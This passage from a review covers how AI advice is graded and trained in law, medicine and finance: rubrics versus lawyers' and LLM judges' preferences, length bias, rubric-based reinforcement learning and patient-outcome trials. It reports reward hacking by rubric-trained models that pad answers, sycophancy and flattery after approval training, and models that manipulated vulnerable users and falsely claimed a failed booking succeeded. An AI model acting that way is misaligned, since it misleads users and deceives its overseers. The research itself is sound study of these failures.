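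The researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level. They compared each method's order of the levels with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation, the measure from the investment-adviser experiment. With three levels, swapping two adjacent levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

Another measure, the win rate, is the share of single comparisons that favored the higher level. For rubrics, each comparison is between the scores one lawyer gave to two answers, and a tie counts as half a win.

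| Measure | Side-by-side choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

### Why the gap in rank correlation looks so large

Lawyers' side-by-side choices had a win rate about 13 percentage points higher than their rubric scores (95% confidence interval 7 to 19), but the choices still departed from the intended order one time in three. The rank correlations suggest a much larger difference, with choices nearly perfect and rubrics nearly useless.

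Most of the contrast comes from pooling the choices of about 17 lawyers on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a gap of 13 points to 30. The same gap also looks about twice as large on the correlation scale as it does in percentages, because that scale runs from −1 to 1.

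In a talk about the study, Yang gave the extreme example of lawyers who are right only 51% of the time. Enough of them, judging independently, will produce a rank correlation close to 1. Adding graders helps a rubric only if better answers score higher on it on average. If the rubric leaves out what makes those answers better, more graders will make the scores more precise without correcting the omission.

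The rank correlation is the relevant figure for someone who can collect many votes to rank a few AI systems. The 67% win rate is a better guide for a firm that asks one partner to check one pair of answers.

The time saving also depends on how many answers are ranked. At the median times, ranking three answers takes three side-by-side choices (about 6 minutes) or three rubric scores (about 14 minutes). Ranking ten answers takes ten rubric scores (about 47 minutes) or, if every pair is compared, 45 choices (about 86 minutes). Researchers usually compare only some of the pairs. The rubric times don't include writing the rubrics.

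### Reversing which answer was longer

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level answer was also longer. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers could therefore have usually picked the higher-level answer just by favoring length.

To test this, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer in each pair was longer and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge again, which gave 300 new choices. The researchers kept the excellent answer and had the model write a new lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one by as many words as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000.

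The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change. Afterwards, they won 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q), in percentage points:

Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The calculation assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed.

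That second assumption is doubtful. A model asked for 3,000 words may add useful analysis, which would give the lawyers good reason to prefer the new answer. It may also add padding that irritates them, in which case the test understates how much they favor length. The 66% therefore doesn't measure bias. The original comparisons also hint that the lawyers weren't choosing by length alone, since they picked the higher level 64% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest.

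The result still considerably weakens the case for side-by-side choices. With length balanced, the formula predicts that excellent answers would win 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because longer answers can also score higher on a rubric, and the study reports no rubric scores for the lengthened answers. Both methods would need to be tested on answers of equal length to show how much of the lawyers' advantage came from recognizing better legal work.

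### LLM judges on the same answers

Yang and colleagues also gave the task to eight LLM judges, all of which did better with side-by-side choices than with rubrics. The table shows win rates for five of them.

| Judge | Choices | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
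| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 looks like a much better judge than the lawyers, but a program that always picked the longer answer would have scored higher, at about 99%. The two Claude models were also judging text written by another Claude model, and may have detected what that model does when told to be excellent.

Several judges did worse than chance with the rubric. GPT-5.4 did so because of its deductions. It awarded an average of 9.4 positive points to intermediate answers, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones. But its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left the excellent answers with the lowest total, 7.3. Deductions may have risen because a longer answer gives a judge more text in which to find something irrelevant or apparently invented. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of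 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

### What the rubrics counted

The lawyers' rubric scores weren't all bunched at the top, so the rubrics were hard enough. But when Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate answers one criterion at a time, about 75% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent answer got more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. The rubrics averaged 13 criteria, so this is a net lead of about half a criterion, and one harsh mark could cancel it.

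A likely reason is that the rubrics mainly checked whether an answer covered the expected points. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that about 80% related to one of the six qualities in the model's instructions, usually completeness. In the talk, Yang described a rubric for analyzing a witness's testimony that gives points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. If two answers quote all the phrases but only one explains why they matter, a lawyer comparing them can favor the one with the explanation, even though the rubric may give no points for it.

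Completeness also varied between the levels, so the rubric scores should have reflected some of the difference. Perhaps a strong model covers the main points even when told to do intermediate-level work.

The study tested these rubrics against this definition of quality, and a rubric with criteria for depth and judgment might do better. When a listener raised this objection, Yang agreed that the proper test would compare preferences with the best possible rubrics. Still, experts wrote the study's rubrics and other experts reviewed them, so they can't be dismissed as careless work. Many organizations that test legal AI would be glad to have rubrics as good.

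Another limitation is that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. GPT-5.4 therefore judged 1,500 pairs in which the qualities varied separately. Its win rate was 58% with side-by-side choices and 45% with the rubric, about the same gap as before. Lawyers didn't judge these mixed answers.

### The most experienced lawyers

Side-by-side choices had the smallest advantage over rubric scores among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience. Their choices matched the intended order 55.7% of the time, and their rubric scores matched it 50.6% of the time. Among lawyers with four to seven years' experience, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%.

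Yang suggested in the talk that a similar pattern was an artifact of the rank correlation, which depends on how many judgments each person makes. The win rate doesn't have that problem, and its gap in the published results is still smallest for the most senior group. But that group had only seven lawyers, so the pattern may be due to chance.

If the difference between junior and senior lawyers is real, the senior lawyers might have read less carefully, been harder to impress with long answers, or disagreed with the instructions about what excellent work looks like. In the last two cases, the intended order would be the faulty standard, and the junior lawyers' higher win rate would show only that their preferences matched the prompt's instructions.

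The lawyers also agreed with each other less than the pooled ranking suggests. When two lawyers compared the same pair of levels on the same task, they favored the same level 55.3% of the time. If each independently had a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, they would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). They usually saw different versions of the answers, which would lower their agreement, but their choices still give little sign that they shared views about particular tasks beyond a general preference for the answers meant to be better.

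These results show which finished pieces of work lawyers preferred. They provide no direct evidence of lay users' choices, or of stated expectations, because nobody asked the lawyers or their clients beforehand what they expected of good advice. The tasks also came from commercial practice, where the reader is usually another lawyer or a company. A different reader, such as a tenant facing eviction, might reasonably prefer the shorter answer.

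### Reasons and pass marks

Nagl accepts the study as the strongest challenge to using rubrics for ranking answers. But for grading exams, Nagl objects that a preference alone gives no reasons and no grade that still holds when the other answers change. The Bradley-Terry formula gives no such grade because it depends only on the ratios between strengths, so three dangerous answers can receive the same strengths as three excellent ones, such as 4, 2 and 1.

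If a rubric stated a filing deadline, every answer that got the deadline wrong would lose points, and the reason would be clear. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and say rubrics remain useful where people need to examine individual criteria.

Nagl's objection is decisive for a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough for the public, but it matters less to a law firm that has already decided to buy one of three acceptable tools. Yang recommends that such a firm collect its own lawyers' preferences, which is sensible if the firm also controls for answer length. Nagl also cites research in which side-by-side comparison ranked essays better than separate scores did, and another study in which it was harder to manipulate with phrases designed to win a high score from any judge.

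In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contracts professors compared answers to 40 questions that students might bring to office hours. They could also flag any answer as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. In 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI answers to other professors' answers about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers. A flag, unlike a choice, doesn't depend on which other answer the professor saw, though it still doesn't record the reason for the judgment.

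Longer answers tended to win here too. But the AI answers won more often than the researchers could predict from length and six other features of the writing, so content probably mattered too. These were short tutoring answers, not advice to clients, who have more to lose from a mistake.

### Comparing answers with a rubric in hand

A grader could consult the rubric while comparing two answers. The best test of this so far comes from the American law school exams discussed earlier, which *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2025) used to compare a model's grades with professors'. According to Nagl, the model did no better or worse when it compared scripts in pairs using the rubric than when it scored them one at a time.

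That result is compatible with JudgmentBench. Students miss whole issues, which graders can easily catch with a rubric. The JudgmentBench answers all came from one capable model and probably differed more in how they handled the same issues. The standard was also different, and a professor who grades with a rubric in mind will tend to agree with a model that has the same rubric, however the model uses it.

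The results were more encouraging in *ResearchQA* (2025), a set of scholarly questions from 75 fields. LLM judges predicted experts' choices better when the researchers combined the judge's own choice with a rubric score for each answer, apparently because the choice and the scores contained different information.

Some side-by-side choices are based on rubric scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for the judge to mark every criterion for both answers, add up the points and choose the answer with the higher total. A judge that follows those instructions can't reward anything the rubric omits. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of legal preferences, also starts from rubrics. Rules or a model score the answers, the researchers select pairs with a clear gap in scores, and a person checks each preference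 against the rubric. These preferences are easier to audit, but they don't show whether a lawyer choosing freely would have disagreed with the rubric.

In *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026), by contrast, several attorneys compare the answers to each task, and their choices determine the ranking. Guha argues that legal quality is a matter of degree and that experts may reasonably disagree about it, so one of Guha's proposals is to rank AI systems separately for each attorney. The tasks include civil legal aid, which JudgmentBench lacks.

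### Similar comparisons in medicine and finance

The closest medical counterpart is *Preferred, Not Safer*, in which Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from a platform where clinicians choose between two AI answers and score each on several criteria from −2 to +2. The study had no answers produced to an intended level of quality, but each clinician used both methods on the same pair. The table covers about 5,160 comparisons and shows how the chosen answer scored against the rejected one.

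| Criterion | Chosen answer higher | Same score | Chosen answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the harmlessness scores differed, the clinicians chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that in 46% of the choices, the chosen answer did not score better on harmlessness, but nearly all of those were ties, and two harmless answers should tie. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a description of individual choices. A clinician's choice and scores may have influenced each other, which would make the two methods look more consistent than they are.

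The 4% still matters because it represents about 200 comparisons in which a clinician preferred the answer they had rated as more harmful. A ranking based on choices would count each of these as a win for that answer.

The researchers also tried to predict the choices from the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness, and then from length, clarity and completeness. The second set predicted the choices slightly better (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing). Elhassan and colleagues treat all three as surface features. Length and clarity are, but completeness often isn't, because an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe.

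The clinicians' ranking of models shows more clearly how preferences can hide a possible safety problem. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so the difference may partly reflect harder cases.

Finance appears to have no equivalent study. For *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a system that writes rubrics for financial research, three analysts chose which of several rubrics they would rather grade with. The paper also tested whether scores from the generated rubrics ranked answers in the same order as human experts' rubric scores. Analysts were not asked which answer they preferred in either test.

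*FinRegQA-EU* (2026), on European financial regulation, avoids side-by-side grading because LLM judges can favor an answer based on its position. Three judges separately scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions on four criteria. All three favored the same answer for only 858 questions, or 40%. The researchers kept 359 of these, where at least one judge scored the two answers far apart, as examples of preferred answers. Those preferences come only from rubric scores, so they don't show whether a financial adviser who saw both answers would have made the same choice.

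## What happens when models are trained on either measure

Developers also use grades to train models, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A measure that works well for grading can fail when used for training. Among ordinary answers, those that meet more of a rubric's criteria may usually be better, but a model trained to meet more criteria will learn ways of meeting them that don't improve its answers, if those ways are easier.

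Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias in the scores grows. In an idealized version of the training, an answer with reward r becomes more likely in proportion to e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a share p of the model's answers have some trait, and the trait adds d to an otherwise equal reward. After training, the share is:

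New share = p × e^(βd) ÷ (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

If 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistaken belief, and agreeing earns one extra point, training raises that share to 54% when β is 1, 76% when it is 2 and 90% when it is 3. The same calculation applies to padding that happens to meet a rubric's criteria. In this account, training amplifies habits the model already has but doesn't create new ones, because a trait that the model never shows stays at zero.

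### A medical model trained on rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions with case-specific rubrics. "Reward hacking" means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

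The judges without the rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges' instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and required them to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, so the judges were combining a generic rubric with an overall judgment. The instructions also favored the original model's style, and no doctor compared the answers. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the judges without rubrics preferred the original on 57% of the questions where both methods produced a clear winner.

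### Misapplied criteria and missing ones

A trained model can gain undeserved points because the judge misapplies a criterion, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes by training with two judges: GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but the whole panel rejected.

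With the weaker judge, the rejected share, measured by points, rose from 39% to 65% during training as the model increasingly learned what would fool the judge. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weaker judge gave about seven times as many undeserved marks as the stronger one, but both made the same three kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the savings example, a judge might credit "keep an eye on your rent" as advice to hold back cash for rent.

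Better judging helps, but it can't explain the reversal in preferences, because the reversal occurred with the model trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred that model when it applied the rubrics, which led it to give points to answers it otherwise considered worse.

About 90% of the rubrics' points were for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% were for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

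An expert can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. A model rewarded using such a list can gain points by adding a sentence, and usually loses none if it is unnecessary. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, where the score rose from 26% to 60% of the available points. Many of these disclaimers were presumably the general advice to see a professional that Hagan found discouraging in legal answers.

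Longer answers contained more false claims, but meeting more of the "include this" criteria had almost no relationship with the percentage of claims that were false. The model may not have become less accurate per sentence, but a patient who reads nearly three times as much text at the same error rate will still encounter nearly three times as many errors.

### How minor points make up for a critical omission

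*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on adding up the points. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and a rubric has these six criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how old the baby is | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical care | 8 | Yes | No |
| Suggests giving fluids | 3 | No | Yes |
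| Suggests light clothing | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | No | Yes |
| Lists common causes | 3 | No | Yes |

The short answer scores 13 out of 25, or 0.52. The long answer scores 17, or 0.68, even though it omits the warning that could matter most. A grader comparing a few answers might notice the problem, but training rewards the higher score, so the model learns to write more like the long answer.

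Models are especially likely to learn to collect easy points because doing so takes no clinical reasoning. Before training any model, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it.

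They then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which they call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the criteria that several physicians had agreed on, which they call appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in a mass of text.

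### Criteria that count only together

One remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, the first two criteria could form an "urgency" group worth 13 points and the other four a "home care" group worth 12. The short answer still scores 13, but the long one gets only 12, because asking the baby's age earns nothing without the warning.

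Meeting a criterion in a group adds, on average, the group's points multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the group's other criteria. If the model gives the urgent warning 20% of the time, asking the age adds an average of 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 points instead of 5. Once the model always asks the age, giving the warning adds all 13. Training therefore favors meeting every criterion in one group over meeting some of the criteria in several.

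*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this with the original wording of the criteria and with a version called ProRubric. In ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points if it applies. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
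|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score from the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Points added up, with a relevance criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, with a relevance criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the scores are combined matters. But a judge that read the whole list and gave one score, the implicit aggregation described earlier, did as well as ProRubric without any groups. For medical advice, the main benefit seems to come from not rewarding each criterion separately.

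The researchers present their result as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed omissions from the rubric, but their own figures suggest that both are right. Adding one criterion, to answer the user's question and stay on the subject, helped nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers reasonably don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion resembles what the physician criteria test. The improvement is still evidence that the original rubrics left something out.

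They also argue that length isn't the underlying cause. When they halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter and appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at that length. The comparison with ProRubric is more convincing, because its answers were longer than the shortened ones but scored almost ten points higher.

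ProRubric leaves much of the problem unsolved. The model trained with it still scores 17 points lower than the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers are still over three times as long. Points from different groups still add up, so in the fever example a model can earn the 12 points for home care while omitting the warning. Two LLM judges that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's model was better than the untrained model.

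The researchers also used rubric scores to choose sample answers for the model to imitate, taking the highest-scoring of six each time. The model trained this way reached 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, though it did worse on a medical exam. The sample answers may have been better than anything the small model could write itself. Even so, picking the best of six existing answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a rubric than thousands of rounds of trial and error.

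### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. If the criterion "well organized" counts only half the time, a model gains less from opening every answer with the same bulleted summary. At any given step, the same criteria apply to all the answers to one question, so their scores remain comparable.

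Without dropout, the training judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model kept rising, but a stronger judge's scores on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2 and then fell, averaging 28.2 over the last third of training. Dropout, which removed about half the criteria, raised that average to 30.1. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 23.2 to 26.2.

The second gain is doubtful, because when the researchers retrained the smaller model with the same dropout rate, it averaged 23.1, no better than without dropout. Most of their other results come from single runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Gains on scientific questions were larger, up to seven points.

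Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it, and it hardly changed the best score (31.5 with dropout, 31.2 without). A developer could do nearly as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak. But finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used in training, and the stronger judge here cost about 20 times as much.

Random dropping works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria, as many do. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%. The researchers report that this brings further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine, but the largest gain again depends on which of two runs they compared. Random dropping also can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

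### Training on users' approval

A model trained on people's approval can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a simple form of overall judgment. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

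Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users and released it. Since the training had rewarded approval, a test of whether users approved was unlikely to reveal the fault.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so this was not a controlled experiment, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when advice goes visibly wrong, but it won't help a user who pays needless interest without realizing that bad advice caused it.

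In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of approval by training a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some users wanted support for harmful behavior, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings when they got it. The model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and gave the others suitable advice, so an average rating across all users would hardly reflect the harm.

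In another test, a booking tool failed, but the simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A model giving advice could hide mistakes in a similar way, because clients often can't see what has gone wrong. However, the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiments show that training on approval can produce such behavior, but not how often it does with real users.

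### Sycophancy before preference training

Training on approval may contribute less to sycophancy than these cases suggest. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates sample answers to instructions, and then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows scores on a test of open-ended advice and personal conflicts, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

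| Model | Text prediction only | After imitating answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Nearly all the increase came from imitating sample answers. Across this test and two others, one of which included medical questions, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The advice test also counts emotional validation and indirect guidance as sycophantic, but a distressed user might reasonably want some of both.

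These results don't rule out OpenAI's thumbs-up signal as a cause of sycophancy, because the three models learned from pairs of answers rather than users' ratings of a live product. The results fit the formula at the start of this section. Preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers earn higher rewards, starting from the level left by earlier training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above that level. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model had already learned.

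Sycophantic language doesn't always make advice harmful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to an ordinary model made people's decisions more accurate on average, even though the model's language was measurably sycophantic.

### Two failures and a combined reward

Both kinds of training would probably make the same advice worse, but in different ways. Suppose a tenant asks whether to withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs. A model trained on a rubric may list every right, form and helpline, and mention the risk of eviction only late in a long answer. If the model is trained on approval instead, it may leave out that risk and tell the tenant to go ahead, because the tenant is angry and wants to hear yes.

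The tenant is more likely to notice the first failure, since anyone can see that an answer is too long. The second is harder to notice because the answer is pleasant to read, but a rubric that checks for the eviction warning would catch it. Each measure can therefore expose some of the damage done by training on the other.

No published study appears to have trained a model on both rubric scores and users' approval in law, medicine or finance. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists general-purpose methods that combine criteria with preferences, for instance by using a checklist to decide which of two answers the model should prefer. The checklist method turns rubric scores into preferences without adding information about what users like.

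In the closest experiment on advice, Williams and colleagues had LLM judges remove problematic conversations before the model learned from simulated users' ratings. This reduced harmful behavior in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the judges missed.

Adding a rubric score to an approval score would also bring back the problem of compensation, since an answer could lose points for omitting the eviction warning and regain them by pleasing the tenant. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a similar problem, in which a new signal weakened the one that had restrained the model. A developer could instead require an answer to meet the critical criteria before approval counts, but that would protect only against omissions the rubric's writers had foreseen.

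## Whether high grades mean better outcomes for the people advised

Training a model to earn higher grades is worthwhile only if the people who receive its answers are better off. A tenant may misread or ignore an excellent answer, or may have left out a fact that would have changed it. Researchers have to track what people do with advice and what happens to them afterwards to find out how often this occurs.

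### What gets lost between a patient and a model

The largest experiment of this kind is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to imagine being the patient in one of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Most did two. For each, they chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

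Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario directly, without a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
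|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

After using a model, participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

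On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. This drop of about 26 percentage points came from what users told the models or how the models responded. The rate in participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower. The scoring may exaggerate the total drop, because one correct condition was enough and a model that lists several has more chances to be right than a participant who lists one.

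Users often left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant whether the headache was sudden.

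Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models' answers included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants did little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random, since 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

A rubric can't detect the first kind of loss when the question describes a complete case, because the case already contains the facts a patient might omit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap" and proposes testing whether a model asks key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans. Rubric writers could turn both into criteria if the test questions are as incomplete as real ones. The second kind of loss is harder to grade, because someone has to check what the reader took from the answer.

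Bean and colleagues also checked whether easier tests would have predicted the participants' results. On related multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but its successes and failures across the scenarios were unrelated to people's. This is a reason for caution about HealthBench, because models generated most of its conversations. But the researchers didn't test any rubric scores, and three models were too few to show whether a higher-scoring model helps its users more.

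Users' approval was also a poor guide to outcomes. People who had used GPT-4o made no better decisions about care than the control group and named fewer relevant conditions, yet they were more likely to recommend language models for medical purposes. Users of the other two models were no more likely than the control group to recommend them.

Current models are far more capable than these three and may be better at asking questions. That should reduce the first loss, but it won't necessarily help someone choose between two plausible suggestions.

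### Better grades in Kenyan clinics

Advice from a model might do more good when it goes to clinicians instead of patients, because clinicians know which symptoms to report. Two studies tested this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. During each visit, a GPT-4o-based tool called AI Consult checked the clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes.

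*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

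| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' grades of the visit records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Opinions of those involved | All surveyed clinicians with the tool said it improved their care | Patients equally satisfied with and without AI |
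| What happened to patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

Neither difference in the last row was statistically significant. In the randomized trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher).

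The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If the tool prevented a quarter of treatment failures, researchers would expect roughly 94 failures without AI and 70 with it, given about 4,700 patients in each group. Statistical significance would require a gap of about 25, so a trial of this size would miss that benefit more than half the time. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients.

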